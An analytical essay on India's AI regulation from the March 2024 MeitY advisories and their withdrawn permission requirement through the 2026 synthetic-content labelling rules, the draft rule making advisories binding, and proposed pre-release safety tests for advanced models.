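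Google also runs YouTube, which depends heavily on safe harbour, so it had the further worry that a failure over Gemini could endanger YouTube's protection. Writing about the 2026 proposal, Sarkar and colleagues say that a platform which ignored an advisory would risk its immunity "for that particular content". ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) says the loss could cover all content on a platform's systems. The narrower reading seems better, since the Government of India's text of section 79(1) ties the immunity to the information that the intermediary hosts or makes available. A cautious company lawyer would still have had to plan for the broader reading.

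### Guidance that companies could not easily ignore

Officials replied that the ministry had not tried to regulate. Vaishnaw had described the first advisory as advice, and IPRMENTLAW (2024) reports that ministry officials called the revised one guidance "rather than a regulatory framework". They were legally correct, and in saying so they conceded the critics' main point, because guidance cannot legally require anyone to get permission.

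The ministry's letter is hard to read as only advice. Its softer words, "advised" and "requested", would have helped the ministry in court. But the permission clause uses "must", and the letter demands immediate compliance and mentions prosecution, which officials would have no reason to do if they only wanted to give advice.

The ministers' posts and press remarks did not strengthen the requirement's legal basis. IAPP asks what legal status a post on Chandrasekhar's personal X account had. Sinha asked which provision would let the government protect a platform that had broken the law. Section 79 does not include official approval among its conditions, so the minister's "insurance policy" had no more basis in the Act than the permission requirement.

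Companies nevertheless had reasons to comply. JSA (2026), a law firm, describes the force of advisories before 2026 as "reputational pressure", and another firm, King Stubb & Kasiva, writes that platforms followed them "on a risk-management basis". According to ThePrint, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined legal consequence. But startups that hoped for government funding had a good reason to avoid a dispute with MeitY, which runs the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme of about $1.3 billion for computing power, AI models and training that the government launched in March 2024.

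A company could have asked a High Court to set the advisory aside under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets High Courts review government actions. When Sinha wrote on 6 March, 17 petitions against the IT Rules were already pending in different courts. But the permission requirement lasted only two weeks, and a lawsuit would have cost more than waiting.

### The 2026 proposal to make advisories binding

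On 30 March 2026 the ministry published draft amendments to the IT Rules in *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (MeitY, 2026). The proposed Rule 3(4) would require an intermediary to "comply with and give effect to" any advisory, clarification, direction or guideline that the ministry issues in writing about the duties in that part of the Rules. Compliance would form part of due diligence under section 79, so a company that ignored an advisory could lose safe harbour.

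The proposed Rule 3(4) is good evidence that the March 2024 letter did not bind anyone. The ministry wrote that it wanted to "strengthen enforceability" of its directions, and it would hardly need a new rule for that if companies already had to obey them. However, it also called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural", and if Rule 3(4) only clarified the law, advisories would have been binding all along.

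The draft also limits the ministry, which would have to state the legal basis of each advisory, specify which intermediaries it covers and what they must do, and keep it consistent with the Act and the Rules. The permission requirement would not have met these conditions, because the ministry named no legal basis for it and set out no way to comply, and the Act did not support it. JSA expects that companies could challenge an overreaching direction under Article 226. Their safe harbour would be at risk while they did so, however, and they may prefer to obey a doubtful order. Sarkar and colleagues also object that the ministry would not have to publish its advisories. It did not publish the letter of 1 March 2024 either.

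They also make a constitutional argument. India's Constitution lets the state restrict free speech only through "law", and only on listed grounds. They read the Supreme Court's decision in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) as requiring an intermediary to act on outside demands only under a court order or a government notification that keeps to those grounds. They write that the Constitution counts notifications as law, whereas advisories are non-binding guidelines. Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly objects that advisories and other executive documents would replace court orders and notifications.

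These critics were attacking the 2026 draft, but their reasoning applies more strongly to the 2024 letter, which had no such rule behind it. The Constitution also requires a law to restrict the freedom to carry on a business. An AI company may find this argument easier to make, because it would not have to persuade a judge that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

The ministry changed the draft on 21 April and extended the consultation to 7 May, according to a submission from JNU (2026), a university in Delhi. After meetings with companies and civil society, the government was considering reissuing past advisories so that they stayed within the Act and the Rules, Mondaq reported. In August an official said that the ministry might bring Rule 3(4), then still a proposal, into force separately from the other amendments, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules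 for stricter compliances* (2026). By November the ministry had also begun discussing whether to keep safe harbour, according to an Indian Express report cited by SFLC.in (2026), a digital-rights group. Ending safe harbour would remove the main penalty for breaking Rule 3(4), which is the loss of that protection.

Other parts of government also issue instructions without stating their authority. In November 2026 CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, published guidelines for security audits of AI systems. The guidelines set four levels of risk and do not relax standards for startups whose systems are high-risk or critical. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reported that the agency had not stated the legal provision behind the guidelines, when they would apply or what would happen to organisations that ignored them.

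## The revised advisory of 15 March and what followed, to December 2026

The ministry issued its revised advisory on the evening of Friday 15 March, one day before the status reports were due. It replaced the first letter entirely. The ministry wrote that the new advisory came "in suppression of" the old one, presumably meaning "in supersession of". The remaining duties were largely the same and more softly worded, but the ministry widened some of them. Inc42 judged that only the language had changed.

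### The two letters compared

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Explicit government permission for "under-testing / unreliable" models | None |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | None |
| Warning label | On "under-testing / unreliable" models | On "under-tested / unreliable" models and further development of them |
| Consent popup | Optional | A popup or an equivalent |
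| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | The same, plus other laws in force |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | The same |
| Notice to users | Consequences of dealing in unlawful material | The same |
| Synthetic content | A label or identifier that shows the tool used, or else the user, the intermediary and the first originator | A label or identifier that shows the tool used and, if a user alters the content, that user or computer |
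| Start | Immediately | Immediately |

The change from "under-testing" to "under-tested" is small but sensible. "Under-testing" describes a chatbot in a careful public trial, but the ministry was complaining about companies that rushed out under-tested models as finished products. Under the new wording, a company could no longer escape the clause by declaring its model finished. The ministry still defined neither "under-tested" nor "unreliable", and the law firm JSA complained in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) that this made compliance difficult. IPRMENTLAW noted that the clause still seemed to cover every AI product, but this mattered much less than on 1 March because the clause now required only a label, which is easy to add.

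The advisory was less clear about what the label should look like. ChatGPT already displayed a line about possible mistakes near its text box, and IPRMENTLAW wondered whether that was "equivalent" to a popup. The lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, thought that minimal disclaimers would be enough. JSA found the popup confusing, because a consent popup normally asks users to agree to something and this one only had to inform them.

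The reference to other laws probably added little, though the law firm AZB & Partners called the result expansive in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Rule 3(1)(b) already includes anything that "violates any law for the time being in force", so platforms already had to try to keep such material off their services. IPRMENTLAW raised the harder question of whether, under the same clause, a user who types an unlawful prompt into a chatbot has "uploaded" unlawful content, and whether the company has permitted it.

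The ministry kept the ban on bias despite the objection that nobody could fully comply. As an example of the difficulty, Tripathy notes that nouns have a gender in most Indian languages, so a model may produce gendered text where a user expected neutral text. A model that translates "the doctor arrived" into Hindi has to choose between a masculine and a feminine verb, and either choice could look like bias. On elections, IPRMENTLAW asked whether a factual statement about a political leader could count as a threat to the electoral process. The ministry did not clarify this, although the Gemini dispute had made it an obvious question.

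The revised advisory most likely dropped the requirement that platforms identify the "first originator" of a deepfake, though lawyers disagreed. JSA thought the requirement remained and that the ministry had added the user who alters the content. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* also lists the first originator. It is weak evidence for what changed, because much of its summary follows the wording of the first letter, including "under-testing" and "Indian Internet", and it omits the new reference to other laws. In the first letter, the clause went on from the intermediary's computer resource to the user and the originator. In the revised letter, as quoted by Udayavani, it ends with the computer resource, and a separate sentence covers users who make changes. AZB & Partners and IPRMENTLAW describe the revised clause in the same way.

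The revised labelling requirement was still difficult to meet. If someone downloads a labelled picture and alters it in another company's editor, the company that labelled it can't control what the editor writes into the file. AZB & Partners pointed out that people can easily remove watermarks, and that the ministry had not specified an acceptable technique. Tripathy expected tagging to be slow and expensive, and recalled that WhatsApp had already run into technical problems with demands to trace the origin of messages.

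### Who received it and whom it covered

According to Inc42, the ministry sent the advisory to eight large intermediaries: Meta's WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, X, Snap, the Indian social network ShareChat, Google (for YouTube and Gemini) and Microsoft (for LinkedIn and OpenAI). Adobe, Krutrim and Sarvam AI (an Indian developer of language models) did not receive it. Adobe's omission is strange, because the clause on synthetic content closely describes image-editing software. Krutrim's omission suggests that the ministry did not count it as a large platform.

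The revised advisory's wording covered many more companies than the ministry had sent it to. It again addressed "intermediaries" and "platforms" without limit, and AZB & Partners noted that the ministry had incorporated none of the ministers' clarifications about startups and significant platforms. Tripathy thought that the ministry was mainly interested in significant social media intermediaries, but advised all intermediaries to follow the advisory until the ministry formally confirmed this. Tripathy also thought that applying it to platforms that are not intermediaries would overreach and could be challenged.

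Inc42, JSA and AZB & Partners all report that the revision dropped the permission requirement, and the labelling clause that Inc42 quotes lets companies offer under-tested models once they have labelled them. One legal note on Mondaq says the revision kept the requirement for the eight recipients only, which is almost certainly a mistake. The note may have combined the list of recipients with Chandrasekhar's earlier remark that only large platforms needed permission.

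### Two companies on three dates

Suppose a company with ten employees wants to open a chatbot it is testing to the public, and a social network with tens of millions of Indian users wants to add a chatbot that also makes pictures.

On 2 March the ministry's letter required both of them to get explicit permission, though neither could have found out where to apply. Both also had to label the chatbot as fallible, keep it free of bias and unlawful output, mark any synthetic content that could mislead, and report to the ministry within two weeks.

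By the evening of 4 March, Chandrasekhar had posted on X that startups did not need permission, so the small company could launch if it was willing to rely on a minister's post. He had also said that the whole advisory was aimed at significant platforms, so the company might reasonably have skipped the label and the report too, though the letter still required both. The social network still needed permission, there was still no procedure for getting it, and its report was due in 12 days.

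On 16 March, the social network and the small company could both launch without asking permission. The social network had to put a warning on its chatbot and build a system for marking pictures and recording alterations, which was much harder than adding the warning. The ministry had not sent the small company the letter, and officials were still saying that the advice was for significant social media intermediaries, but the text covered the company if it was an intermediary at all. The cautious course was to add a warning beneath the text box and a paragraph to the terms of service.

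If the small company instead supplied its model to the social network, their contract could have imposed duties on it. Tripathy expected intermediaries to demand warranties, audits and indemnities from developers, even those outside the IT Rules. These demands would have been a real burden for a company of ten people, and an exemption for startups would not have removed them.

### Competing readings of the reversal

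Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, gives the most favourable account. His *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) treats the withdrawal as evidence of an agile government that wants the economic benefits of AI and acts on problems as they arise. In his view, the revised advisory returned responsibility to companies, while the government kept "the hammer" nearby in case they let misinformation spread. He expected the change to encourage OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring untested models to India.

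The government did correct itself quickly. But Nachiappan also cites the chipmaker Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian companies Reliance and Tata as a sign that the government's approach was working. Nvidia announced those partnerships in September 2023, six months before the advisory, so they show that India was attractive to AI companies but not how companies responded to the reversal.

Mohanty and Sahu, writing for the think tank Carnegie, describe the advisory as a jolt to industry. The ministry dropped the permission requirement after two weeks, but a company that shares this view would not find that very reassuring, because the ministry could introduce another requirement just as suddenly.

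Indian critics blamed the lack of consultation. AZB & Partners, citing media reports, traces both letters to discussions inside the ministry about the planned Digital India Act. It adds that officials had discussed amending Rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models if the Act took too long. If so, the ministry had been working on the subject for months and had time to publish a draft, and startups would quickly have pointed out the problem with the word "unreliable".

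The critics have the better explanation. In the two weeks, the ministry removed the clause that had caused the outcry but left most of the other defects in place. It did not define its terms or write the startup exemption into the text, as a nimble government would have. It did consult on its next attempt at AI labels.

### Labels become binding

On 22 October 2025 the ministry published draft amendments to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information" and invited comments. The draft would have required a label covering at least 10% of an image, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The ministry dropped those percentages from the final rules, which it notified on 10 February 2026 and which took effect on 20 February.

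The 2026 rules cover audio, images and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. Ordinary editing, such as colour correction or compression, is exempt. An intermediary whose tools can make such content has three main duties:

- use reasonable technical measures to stop unlawful examples, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and forged documents;
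- label the rest prominently;
- embed permanent metadata or another record of origin, with a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible.

It must not let users remove the label or the metadata. Significant social media intermediaries must also ask users, before they post, whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label any content that is synthetic. The same amendments cut the deadline for removing unlawful material after a court order or official notice from 36 hours to three.

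The penalty for a missing label is the possible loss of safe harbour, with no separate fine. The rules treat a platform that knowingly permits violations, or fails to act on them, as having failed in its due diligence. This leaves an old problem unsolved, because the penalty does not affect an image generator that is not an intermediary and so has no safe harbour.

The 2026 rules are stricter than the March 2024 advisory because they are binding, but they cover less. They exclude text, which the advisory included. The identifier must point to the intermediary's system but need not name the user who altered the file. The rules also include the qualifier "technically feasible", a concession the ministry did not make in either letter.

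The IT Rules already required notice to users, another of the advisory's duties, and the 2026 amendments raised its minimum frequency from once a year to once every three months. The warning that a chatbot's answers may be wrong did not become a rule, and neither did the clause on bias and elections. The ministry thus made binding the part of the advisory that dealt with deepfakes, the subject it had started with in 2023, and left the part that grew out of the Gemini dispute as advice.

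### From guidelines to a promised law

For more than a year and a half after the reversal, the government moved away from permission requirements. In November 2025 the ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines, drafted by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, the head of CeRAI. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The committee concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing laws could deal with many of the risks and the government could amend them where they fell short. It recommended voluntary measures by companies, a group to coordinate policy across government, and a role for India's AI Safety Institute in research and testing. It also wanted clarity on how the definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate content.

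In December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing laws, but by July 2026 it had decided to start drafting AI regulation.

Vaishnaw made the change public on 8 October. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he promised a "regulation-focused consultation paper" within a month and called safety the most important point. He spoke at length about deepfakes, said industry would have to take primary responsibility for AI's risks, and argued that legislation alone could not govern the technology: "We have to bring a techno-legal solution." On 23 October he went further, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes's *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

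This was a considerable change for a minister who had told Parliament in 2023 that the government was not considering an AI law. The earlier position may have been right at the time, since the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. But a company planning around the November 2025 guidelines had less than a year before the government abandoned one of their main conclusions.

### Proposed tests before release

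The idea of a check before release had returned by 16 November, when the Gujarati-language outlet Akila News (2026) reported that the central government was considering mandatory safety tests before companies release advanced AI models to the public. According to the report, the ministry might publish its consultation paper in December and allow about 60 days for comments. Regulators in banking, the stock market and telecoms might set special rules for their own sectors, and the government might take legislation forward in Parliament's Budget session, which usually opens around the end of January. These details are tentative, because Akila News was relaying another report that it did not name and stressed that the plans were still under consideration.

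If Akila News describes the plan accurately, one difference from the 2024 permission requirement is the models it would cover. The March 2024 requirement applied to models that were unreliable or still in testing, while the new rules would apply to very powerful models because of the risks they create. Krutrim's chatbot of February 2024, which got a cricket result wrong, would have needed permission under the old approach but would probably need no test under the new one. A highly capable model that rarely makes mistakes could need a test under the new rules even if it would not have needed permission in 2024. A threshold based on capability would also exempt most startups without the need to define "startup", though the government has not yet said where the threshold would be.

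The procedure would also differ from 2024, when companies got an immediate instruction by letter with no legal provision behind it. This time they would see a published proposal and have two months to object. An Act of Parliament might follow, which could supply the legal power the ministry had lacked.

If a developer only has to run published tests and send the results to the government, the developer still decides when to launch. In 2024 Tripathy cited the US executive order of October 2023 as an example of such a rule. The order, since revoked, required some AI developers to share safety-test results with the government but created no licence. If an Indian official must approve the results before launch, the test becomes a permission requirement. The old worry about political pressure would then return, although it would be weaker if the tests covered dangers such as cyberattacks and not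 what a model writes about politicians. Tripathy advised the ministry in 2024 to set out the parameters, the standards and the approval process if it ever wanted to require prior permission again.

The consultation paper did not appear within the month Vaishnaw had given. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported a further delay amid global concerns over AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings are awkward for a plan built around release, because the models had produced dangerous knowledge before the public could use them, and a rule that applies only when a company offers a model to users in India would not have covered them.
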